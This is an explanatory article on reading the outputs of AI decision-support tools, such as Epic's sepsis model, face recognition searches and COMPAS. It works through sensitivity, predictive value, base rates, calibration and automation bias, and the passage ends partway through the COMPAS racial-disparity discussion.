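# Interpreting the Outputs of AI Decision-Support Tools in High-Stakes Decisions

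## From a tool's output to a decision

AI decision-support tools give a person an output about a case and leave the decision to that person. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may be getting worse, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and child-protection agencies to sort reports of abuse. Police forces and armies use them to decide where to look. The output rarely answers the question the person has to settle. A doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics now, for example, sees a number on the screen. Interpreting the output means working out how much it should change the decision. People make mistakes both by following outputs they should have doubted and by dismissing outputs that were better than their own judgment.

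The simplest output is a score, a number the tool assigns to a case. Judges in several American states receive scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. A 7 means the defendant falls in the seventh tenth of a comparison group, not that the chance of a new offence is 70%. A flag is a yes-or-no output that usually appears when a score passes a threshold. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about child abuse and neglect see a score from 1 to 20, and the highest scores trigger a default instruction to investigate, which a supervisor can override. A ranking puts cases in order. Until 2019, Chicago's police used the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their estimated risk of shooting someone or being shot. Even for a person near the top, both might be unlikely. Some tools mark a region of an image. The US military's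 Project Maven, which began in 2017, runs image-recognition software over drone video and draws boxes around objects for an analyst to check. Language models produce written advice. OpenEvidence, for example, answers American doctors' clinical questions in a few paragraphs with references.

### One patient, from record to treatment

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs and is often fatal. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Many American hospitals therefore run a sepsis prediction model from Epic, which also supplies their electronic records. The second version of the model was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary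 Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a woman of 68 comes into an emergency department at nine in the evening with a fever and some confusion. A sepsis model uses the age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' entries and drugs in her record. Her daughter's remark that she has not been herself since morning affects the result only if it is recorded in a field the model uses. A sepsis tool "can't help you with what it can't see", an emergency doctor told Henry, Kornfield and colleagues for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022). Some data also arrive late. In the first hour, before a blood count comes back, Epic's sepsis scores vary so much that the company advises against using them. For that reason, Wong and colleagues had to leave out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at their four health systems.

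The model is a large set of decision trees that Epic fitted to past patients. It uses 66 features drawn from 900 candidates, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. To fit the model, each past patient must be labeled as having had sepsis or not. The usual label counts patients as septic only if staff ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated is labeled as not having had it. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits, they found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of them, depending on the definition.

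A tool's inputs can also make its score misleading. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its score partly reflected what doctors already suspected. On data from before any test or treatment, its accuracy was no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). The second version's performance dropped only slightly when Wong and colleagues tested it using only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

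The software calculates a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. At half past ten the woman's score is 22, which does not mean she has a 22% chance of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 on this scale did not mean a 60% risk. A reader needs local figures to convert any score into a probability.

Whether a score of 22 triggers an alert depends on the hospital. Epic suggests 25 as a threshold for a first evaluation, and each hospital then picks its own. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 at the University of Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so the woman's 22 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in Georgia. Each site had first tuned the model on its own records, so a 22 does not mean quite the same thing at both. A lower threshold means fewer missed cases but more false alarms, so choosing one requires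 deciding how bad each kind of mistake is.

By one in the morning her score is 41 and the alert appears, unless something has muted it. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on records from three Boston-area hospitals, the model's ability to tell patients apart fell almost to chance. They suspect that false alarms early in a stay had muted later alerts that mattered. Even without muting, half of the alerts that preceded sepsis came two hours or less before it.

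After a tool issues an alert, someone has to read it. Henry and colleagues, whose affiliations include the company Bayesian Health, studied a different sepsis tool, TREWS, at five hospitals. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts, though for only 53% within an hour. Of the evaluated alerts, 38% were for patients who turned out to have sepsis. The 89% response rate is unusually high, as they note that users of most such systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts.

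Showing people an alert does not always change treatment. In a randomised trial by Scott and colleagues, summarised in the scoping review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, making a septic-shock alert visible barely changed the rate of early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%). Other randomised trials found gains. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes an emergency department where a flag that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The results probably differ partly because the alerts prompted different responses. Gallo and colleagues, also in the scoping review, studied a tool that predicts deterioration,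 where a score above a threshold prompted a short meeting between a nurse and a doctor. Among patients close to the threshold, those just above it needed their care escalated less often, by 10.4 percentage points, although patients on either side were about equally ill.

### What the accuracy figures mean

The table below scales the results of Tuttle and colleagues to 1,000 hospital stays, with the threshold at 25.

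| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No flag | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the tool flags, here 20 of 33, or about 61% (62% before rounding to whole patients). Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, here 847 of 967, or 88%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, here 20 of 140, or about 14%. People easily mix up sensitivity and positive predictive value because the same 20 patients appear in both, but sensitivity is a share of the patients who have sepsis. A doctor looking at an alert knows only that the patient was flagged, and so needs the positive predictive value. It is low mainly because sepsis is rare.

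Unlike all of these numbers, AUROC doesn't change when a hospital moves its threshold. It is the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Tuttle and colleagues got 0.86 when they compared patients by their highest scores, but clinicians can't know during a stay whether a patient's score has peaked. When the team instead tested the same model on the same patients hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta and colleagues saw a much smaller drop, from 0.89 to 0.84, with a version trained on their own hospitals' data. An AUROC in a brochure therefore means little unless the reader knows which calculation produced it.

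Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients it gives a 10% risk will have the condition. A tool can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Halving every probability, for example, does not change the AUROC. Dutta and colleagues rescaled the Epic score to run from 0 to 1 and found a calibration error of 0.05, or roughly an average gap of 5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. That gap is larger than the share of visits that involved sepsis, which was 2.9%.

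External validation means testing a tool on people, places or times other than those its makers used to build it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. For the second version, Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92, similar to the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported.

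### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The terms for how people use such outputs come from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, which become more common when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. The same problem arises on a hospital ward where six in seven alerts are false.

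Around the same time, the psychologists Mosier, Skitka and colleagues were studying pilots. *Automation Bias* uses that phrase for the errors people make when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka says people make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated warning or instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which nearly every pilot shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although five other fire indicators were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

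*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) added a distinction, kept by later researchers, between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. A person can trust a tool but have no time to use it. The paper calls trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. As an example of too much trust, it describes the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Its example of too little trust is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

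Over-reliance is following an output one should have rejected or discounted, and under-reliance is rejecting or discounting an output one should have followed. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of doing one's own checking.

### When following a wrong output is a mistake

Both definitions depend on the word "should", but many experiments leave it out. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. In ten of them, the researchers judged reliance by whether the advice was correct: accepting wrong advice counted as over-reliance, and rejecting right advice counted as under-reliance. This rule is easy to apply, but it counts participants as over-reliant even if they had reached the same wrong answer on their own and the advice did not change it.

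Judging reliance by the answer key also treats bad luck as bad reasoning. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor alone in 70, and nothing available to the doctor shows which ten outputs are wrong. The doctor's best policy is to follow every output, but the ten resulting errors are counted as over-reliance. A colleague who ignores a fifth of the outputs at random, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, has about nine errors counted as over-reliance but is right in only 86 cases instead of 90.

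It is fairer to judge a decision by what the person could have known. That includes whatever was on the screen, in the record and at the bedside, anything they had time to check, and how often the tool is right about such patients. If an alert like the woman's leads to an examination and a blood test, acting on all 140 flags in the table is sensible because it finds the 20 patients with sepsis, even though the other 120 don't have it. If a flag led straight to a dangerous treatment, acting on it alone would be over-reliance, even for the 20. Thirteen of the 860 patients without a flag also develop sepsis. A doctor who examined one of them carefully and found nothing made no error of reasoning. But a doctor who noticed clammy skin and falling blood pressure and ruled out sepsis because there was no alert did make an error, even if the patient was fine by morning.

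Experimenters can apply this test when they control what participants know. Skitka told students in a simulated cockpit that their gauges were always right and that their automated aid was not, but they still followed the aid against the gauges in an average of 3.9 of 6 cases. This was over-reliance by any definition, because the gauges showed the correct reading. Using the aid was still a good idea overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of all 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without one.

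Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker who follows a tool's correct advice about which of two paths is shorter, and is hurt in a storm because that path has no shelter. Neither the correct advice nor the injury shows whether the hiker decided well, since the shorter path may have been the wrong thing to look for. Benk and Sokol doubt that a formal benchmark can help in such cases. The one they discuss, from Guo and colleagues, compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of every outcome and updates probabilities correctly on the evidence. They object that it works only once the decision problem is settled. This objection is strong for a social worker deciding whether to remove a child from their home, because people disagree about what a good result would be. It is weaker for sepsis, because there are few options, researchers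 can estimate the harm of late treatment and of needless antibiotics, and a hospital can check its doctors' decisions against the information they had at the time.

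## What a flag means when the condition is rare or common

About 14% of the patients flagged in the Boston-area hospitals had sepsis. That figure depends not only on sensitivity and specificity but also on the base rate, the share of all patients who have the condition.

Call the base rate b. A share b of all patients have sepsis, and the tool flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. The other 1 − b do not have sepsis, and the tool wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. Positive predictive value is the true flags divided by all the flags:

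positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

This is a case of Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, including MetroHealth in Cleveland. Sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the MetroHealth visits they analysed, and the model had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96% there. Out of 10,000 such visits, 180 involve sepsis, and the model flags 108 of them. It also flags 393 of the 9,820 visits without sepsis. So 108 of the 501 flags, or 22%, are correct. The published value is 20%, and the difference is due to rounding.

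The same rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), or how many times more often the tool flags a patient with the condition than a patient without it. At MetroHealth it is 60/4, or 15. The odds of sepsis start at about 1 to 55, and a flag multiplies them by 15, giving 15 to 55, which is again a probability of a little over one in five. The likelihood ratio for the absence of a flag is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is 0.42 here and lowers the probability from 1.8% to 0.8%. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) expresses the rule in logarithms, so that the base rate and the likelihood ratio become separate terms in a sum. A user who moves to a new population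 can then replace the base-rate term and keep the likelihood-ratio term.

With sensitivity held at 60% and specificity at 96%, the base rate changes the meaning of a flag as follows.

| Base rate | Probability after a flag | Probability without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| 1.8% | 22% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 63% | 4% |
| 50% | 94% | 29% |

Most flags are false when the condition is rare. When it is common, flags are reliable, and the danger is that patients without a flag have the condition, as 29% of them do in the last row.

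### One model in four health systems

The table below uses the thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site. The likelihood ratios follow from Wong and colleagues' rounded figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
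| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 3.5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Positive predictive value, whole stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value, next 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

MetroHealth has the best AUROC, but flags there are right less often than in Oregon or at Emory. A flag is three times as strong a sign of sepsis at MetroHealth as in Oregon. But patients in Oregon are three and a half times as likely to have sepsis before any flag, which more than offsets the weaker evidence.

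Suppose Oregon's managers had seen only MetroHealth's results and corrected them for their own base rate. MetroHealth's likelihood ratio of 15 and Oregon's base rate of 6.4% give a positive predictive value of 51%, about twice what Wong and colleagues found in Oregon. The reverse calculation, with Oregon's accuracy and MetroHealth's base rate, gives 8%, but the real figure was 20%. Correcting for the base rate gave the wrong answer both times because the model's accuracy also differed between the two places.

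With a score of 22, the 68-year-old woman would be flagged in Michigan, where flagged patients have a 13% chance of sepsis, but not at Emory, where unflagged patients have a chance of about 1.5%. Neither figure is her individual risk, because each is an average over patients with different scores. Michigan's flagged patients include people who scored 15 and people who scored 90, and a score of 22 at Emory is probably more worrying than most unflagged scores. The model has already used her age, so her score reflects at least some of the extra risk that might lead a doctor to raise the 13%. Septic patients in Michigan had a median age of 66, against 50 for the rest.

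The last row of the table counts every score separately, much like the hour-by-hour test in the Boston area, while the row above it counts each visit once. Counting each score is closer to what a nurse who gets an alert wants to know. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. Staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case.

In Michigan, a flag's predictive value was lower with a four-hour window because the base rate was much lower, even though the flag's likelihood ratio rose from 3.5 to about 6. Most stretches of a hospital stay contain no onset of sepsis, and the published figures imply that only about 0.3% of scores came within four hours before one. Over 12 hours the predictive value was 3% to 5%. Counting scores followed by sepsis at any later point in the stay raised it to between 13% and 26%, or four to eight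 alerts per case. Wong and colleagues think this longer horizon suits measures that apply to a whole stay, such as putting a patient on a watchlist.

Even these figures may overstate the model's accuracy. Staff saw the model's alerts during the study, so an alert could prompt the orders for cultures and antibiotics that later made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues expect this distortion to be limited because they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, and the old version had already been sending alerts.

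### How probable is probable enough

Whether a 13% chance of sepsis justifies acting depends on what the action costs and what a miss costs. Let C_FP be the harm of acting on a patient who does not have the condition, and C_FN the harm of failing to act on one who does. If the probability is p, acting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × C_FP and waiting has an expected harm of p × C_FN. Acting is better when the second is larger, which happens when

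p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a death, but someone has to decide how many needless treatments are as bad as one missed case. The ratio also depends on the action. Ten minutes of a nurse's time is a small burden, so it is justified at a much lower probability than strong antibiotics, which have side effects.

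If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a whole-stay flag justifies action at all four health systems, but a four-hour flag doesn't at any of them. Acting on a 2% chance is justified only if a miss is at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be true when the action is a look at the patient.

The formula also shows where a flag is useless. In the first table, with a 10% cut-off for acting, a doctor whose patients have a base rate of 50% should act on everyone, because even patients without a flag have a 29% risk. At a base rate of 0.1%, the doctor should act on no one, because a flag raises the risk only to 1.5%. The tool affects the decision only when the cut-off falls between the risk with a flag and the risk without one.

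Positive predictive value is an average across all flagged patients, which leads to a common mistake when hospitals set thresholds. If a tool ranks patients sensibly, those just above the threshold have a lower risk than flagged patients as a group. A hospital that wants to act on patients whose risk is at least 10% should set the threshold at the score where patients have a 10% risk. If it instead lowers the threshold until 10% of flagged patients have the condition, staff will act on many patients whose risk is well below 10%.

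The person who reads a flag has rarely chosen the threshold. For Epic's model, the hospital chooses it. Researchers often fix a sensitivity instead, as Wong and colleagues did to compare sites. That is reasonable for a comparison, but a hospital that adopted 60% sensitivity as its target would be accepting a trade-off it hadn't examined. At that sensitivity, the model raises almost seven false flags for each true one in Michigan and about three in Oregon.

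### Searching for a face among millions

Police use face recognition to identify someone in a photograph, often a still from a security camera. The software compares the photograph with every picture in a database, such as a collection of mugshots, and gives each pair a similarity score. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, runs the main independent tests of this software. *Face Recognition*, by NIST researcher Grother (2026), describes two ways to set up a search. One returns only faces that score above a threshold, which the system's owner sets as a matter of policy. The other, which investigators use, returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low their scores. If the culprit is not in the database, the second kind of search produces a false candidate every time.

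For searches with a threshold, the false match rate is the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold. A search for someone who is absent from a database of N people avoids a false match only if none of the N comparisons scores above it. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* therefore gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N. When this chance is small, it is roughly N × the false match rate, so a database with ten times as many people produces about ten times as many false alarms.

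Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million. An honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching someone on the list, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce five false matches daily.

If police ran the same software at the same threshold on a database of 12 million people, each search would produce 12 false matches on average. Suppose there is an even chance that the culprit is in the database. Each search would then produce about half a true match on average, so any one match would have about a 4% chance of being right. If police already had a suspect and compared only that person's photograph, the same score would be very strong evidence, because the chance of a false match would be one in a million. An officer who sees "one in a million" next to a match needs to know how many people the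 software checked.

The usual remedy is a higher threshold, which also causes more misses. To produce a false match in only 0.3% of searches for people who are absent from a database of 12 million, the software needs a false match rate of about one in four billion per comparison. This arithmetic doesn't apply to every algorithm. According to NIST, a significant minority do not treat a search as a series of separate comparisons, and some of these hold the false alarm rate constant as the database grows.

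The best algorithms now make very few errors on good photographs. NIST ranks them by how often they miss a person who is in the database when the false alarm rate is fixed at 0.3%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. In 2025 NEC led the category for 12 million mugshots with an error rate of 0.07%, as Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports. In August 2026 a rival, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced that it had taken first place in every mugshot identification category.

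A miss rate of 0.07% and a false alarm rate of 0.3% give a match a likelihood ratio of about 333. The base rate is the chance that the culprit is in the database. If that chance is 50%, a match is right 99.7% of the time. If it is 1%, as it might be for a first-time offender or a visitor from elsewhere, the figure falls to 77%, and at 0.1% it falls to 25%. If a search always returns a list of candidates, getting a result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that the culprit is in the database, and the top candidate cannot be right more often than the culprit is there.

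Security footage is usually lower in quality than a mugshot. Grother says a search succeeds when the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old and the new one has few quality problems. Very low-resolution images can give two strangers a high similarity score. False matches are also more common for some groups, including women, East Asians, Africans, the very young and the old, though the size of the gap varies a lot between algorithms. Grother shows one algorithm that gave false matches in 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women, at a threshold meant to produce 1 in 500. NIST explains that a system applies a single threshold to everyone because it usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. A match is therefore much weaker evidence about some people than about others.

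Investigators can also weaken a match by lowering the search threshold. In an example Grother attributes to the company Clearview AI, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and the user may then lower the threshold to 42, which brings up two leads. Those leads deserve less confidence than a match at 45 would, and the empty first search was some evidence that the culprit is not in the database.

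Several people have gone to jail after a false match. In 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a fast-food restaurant. He said he had been over 300 miles from the town, but police rejected his alibi mainly because of a face-recognition match, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. He was later cleared, and he sued in June 2026. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that she spent six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million.

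The distances in these cases should have made police more suspicious of the match. People who commit a crime in a town often live near it, while a false match can come from anywhere the database covers. An officer who then compares the two photographs and sees a resemblance adds little evidence, because the software picked that face out of millions for its resemblance. Grother adds that people are far worse than the software at comparing unfamiliar faces. Evidence the search did not use, such as phone records or a witness to the alibi, is much more useful.

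A federal judge in Kentucky took a similar view in November 2026, refusing to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a detective over an arrest involving a face recognition match. Police in Florence had arrested Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio's complaint says department policy allowed officers to use face recognition only for leads. The court has not yet decided whether the detective is liable.

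CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many mistakes went undiscovered.

### When accuracy changes along with the base rate

Correcting for the base rate assumes, as textbooks often do, that a test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one population to the next. Sadatsafavi and colleagues dispute this, citing an analysis of 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests as evidence that performance varies with how common a disease is.

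Their explanation starts from the causes of a disease, using the example of a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer. Some women with the mutation never get cancer, because something else must also happen, and some women without it do, for other reasons such as smoking. The sensitivity of a test for the mutation is the share of cancer patients who carry it. If smoking is more common in a second country, a larger share of the cancers there will occur in women without the mutation, so sensitivity will be lower even though the test detects the mutation just as well.

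Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrate the size of the problem with invented numbers. In one population, 47% of people have the disease, as do 75% of those who test positive. In a second population, those figures are 62% and 80%. Applying the first population's 75% to people who test positive in the second gives a figure five points too low. Using the first population's sensitivity and specificity with Bayes' rule gives 85%, which is five points too high. Among people who test negative in the second population, 53% have the disease. Bayes' rule also gives 53%, while the uncorrected figure is 38%. In simulations with 10,000 pairs of populations, no method was always best. Correcting for the base rate lost less information than leaving the predictive values unchanged when the different causes of a disease tended to rise together, which the researchers think is common.

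The correction does badly on the four health systems, which are a harder test. Using each site's results to predict the positive predictive value at each of the others gives twelve predictions. In at least nine of them, the first site's unchanged figure is closer to the actual value than the figure corrected for the base rate. For instance, MetroHealth's 20% is a better guess for Oregon's 26% than the corrected 51%. This happens because the model tended to be less accurate where sepsis was more common, so the differences in accuracy and base rate partly cancelled out. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, which treat more complicated patients. More of their sepsis cases also began after the patient had left the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues note that such cases are harder to predict.

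Four sites are too few to support a rule against correcting for the base rate, and their base rates differ by less than a factor of four. Ignoring the base rate is a much worse mistake when the gap is larger, as it is between a whole stay and the next four hours. But even a corrected figure is only an estimate until a hospital has checked its own flags. A threshold chosen at one hospital also may not work at another. In Michigan the model reached 60% sensitivity at a threshold of 14, so a hospital there that copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35 would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, even after correcting for the base rate.

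## What a stated probability says about one case

Some tools state a probability directly. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 130 clinical tools and found that 68 gave a probability with no information about how uncertain it was. One of the paper's examples is BASH-GN, which assesses the risk of sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. For a 54-year-old woman who has high blood pressure and snores loudly, it gives 30.9%. Gray and colleagues point out that this could mean that 31% of similar patients have sleep apnea, that she has it on 31% of nights, or that she has it for 31% of the time she is asleep.

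Risk models normally estimate the share of similar patients who have a condition. A single patient either has the condition or does not, so researchers can check the estimate only against groups of patients.

### Measuring calibration

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through these checks with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The test data came from 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer.

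The simplest check is to add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of patients who had the condition. ADNEX's probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but the actual number was 23% higher, so its estimates were too low on average.

A calibration plot shows at which risk levels a model's estimates are too high or too low. Researchers sort patients into, say, ten equal groups by estimated risk, then plot each group's average estimate against the share who had the condition. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. ADNEX's curve ran almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk at nearly every level. The average calibration error summarizes the gaps between the points and the diagonal in one number. That number depends on how the researchers form the groups and does not show whether the estimates were too high or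 too low.

The calibration slope measures whether the probabilities are too spread out. A slope below 1 means they are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so the spread was about right and the main error was in the overall level of the probabilities.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Giving 80% to a patient who has cancer adds 0.04, and giving it to one who does not adds 0.64. If the true chance is p and the tool states q, the expected score is

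(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q equals p, and the second is unavoidable, so no wrong probability can score better than the right one on average. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure with this property "proper". A low Brier score can still mislead, because the score also depends on the base rate. A tool that gives every patient the base rate scores 0.25 when half of them have the condition but about 0.01 when 1% do, although it is equally uninformative in both cases.

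ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 on the same women whose risks it underestimated, since AUROC depends only on the order of the patients. Recalibration corrects the probabilities without rebuilding the model. The usual method turns each probability into log odds (the logarithm of the odds) and fits two numbers, a and b, to patients whose outcomes are known:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

The number a moves all the estimates up or down, and b changes their spread. With b fixed at 1, the best value of a for ADNEX was 0.81, which multiplies the odds by about 2.25. A stated 10% becomes 20%, and a stated 50% becomes 69%. Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order of estimated risk, so it cannot make a tool better at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

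Van Calster and colleagues discuss 32 performance measures and warn against 15 of them, including some common ones. In the published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), they ask researchers to report AUROC, a calibration plot, the distribution of estimates among patients with and without the condition, and a measure of whether the tool improves decisions. The list omits the share of patients classified correctly, a measure that gives equal weight to a missed cancer and a needless operation. Most summary measures of this kind got worse for ADNEX after recalibration, even though its probabilities improved.

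To judge whether ADNEX improves decisions, one can add up the harm from each kind of mistake. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 164 had benign tumours, and missed 20 cancers. That threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as needless advanced surgery. If each needless operation counts as one unit of harm, the total is 20 × 9 + 164, or 344 units. Giving every woman advanced surgery would miss no cancers but would be needless for 460 women, a total of 460 units. Using the model therefore reduces the harm by a quarter, a figure that cannot be calculated from the AUROC.

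### Right on average, wrong for everyone

Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a disease. Half of them have a parent with the disease, and 150 of those 500 (30%) develop it. Of the other 500, 50 (10%) develop it. Overall, 200 of the 1,000 patients develop the disease, which matches the predicted 20%. The tool's calibration plot is a single point on the diagonal and its average calibration error is zero, but 20% is too low for the patients with an affected parent and too high for the rest.

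The error affects treatment. If treatment makes sense above a 15% risk, doctors who trust the tool will treat all 1,000 patients, including 500 whose risk is 10%. If treatment makes sense above 25%, they will treat nobody, including 500 whose risk is 30%. A better tool would estimate a 10% risk for the first group and a 30% risk for the second. Its AUROC would be 0.66 instead of 0.5, and its Brier score 0.15 instead of 0.16, but the average calibration error would be zero for both tools.

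The remedy is to check calibration within groups. COMPAS, the tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10, fails this check when men and women are compared. In Broward County, Florida, 61.2% of the men it rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk of reoffending. The developer, Northpointe, offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

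Checking calibration in a few large groups may not be enough. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lender whose model assigns every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that figure is the community's average, the model is perfectly calibrated for the community, but it hurts the members who would have repaid. Calibrating for every possible subgroup is infeasible because it would require almost perfect predictions from limited data. The paper proposes a compromise called multicalibration, which requires calibration in all sufficiently large, possibly overlapping groups that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as a combination of four attributes.

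Their algorithm starts with any set of predictions and looks for a group in which people with about the same stated probability have an average outcome that differs from it. It shifts those predictions and repeats the search until no gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. In the example above, it would find the patients with an affected parent if the records included family history. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that these changes need not reduce overall accuracy. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes a weaker, simpler standard called multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average prediction in each group match the average outcome. Both standards depend on which groups the developers choose to search, and *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns that multicalibration may overlook other groups.

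### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's main complaint about COMPAS concerned race. It followed 7,214 Broward County defendants for two years and counted a score of 5 or more as a flag. Its figures for Black and white defendants give the following rates.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
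| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
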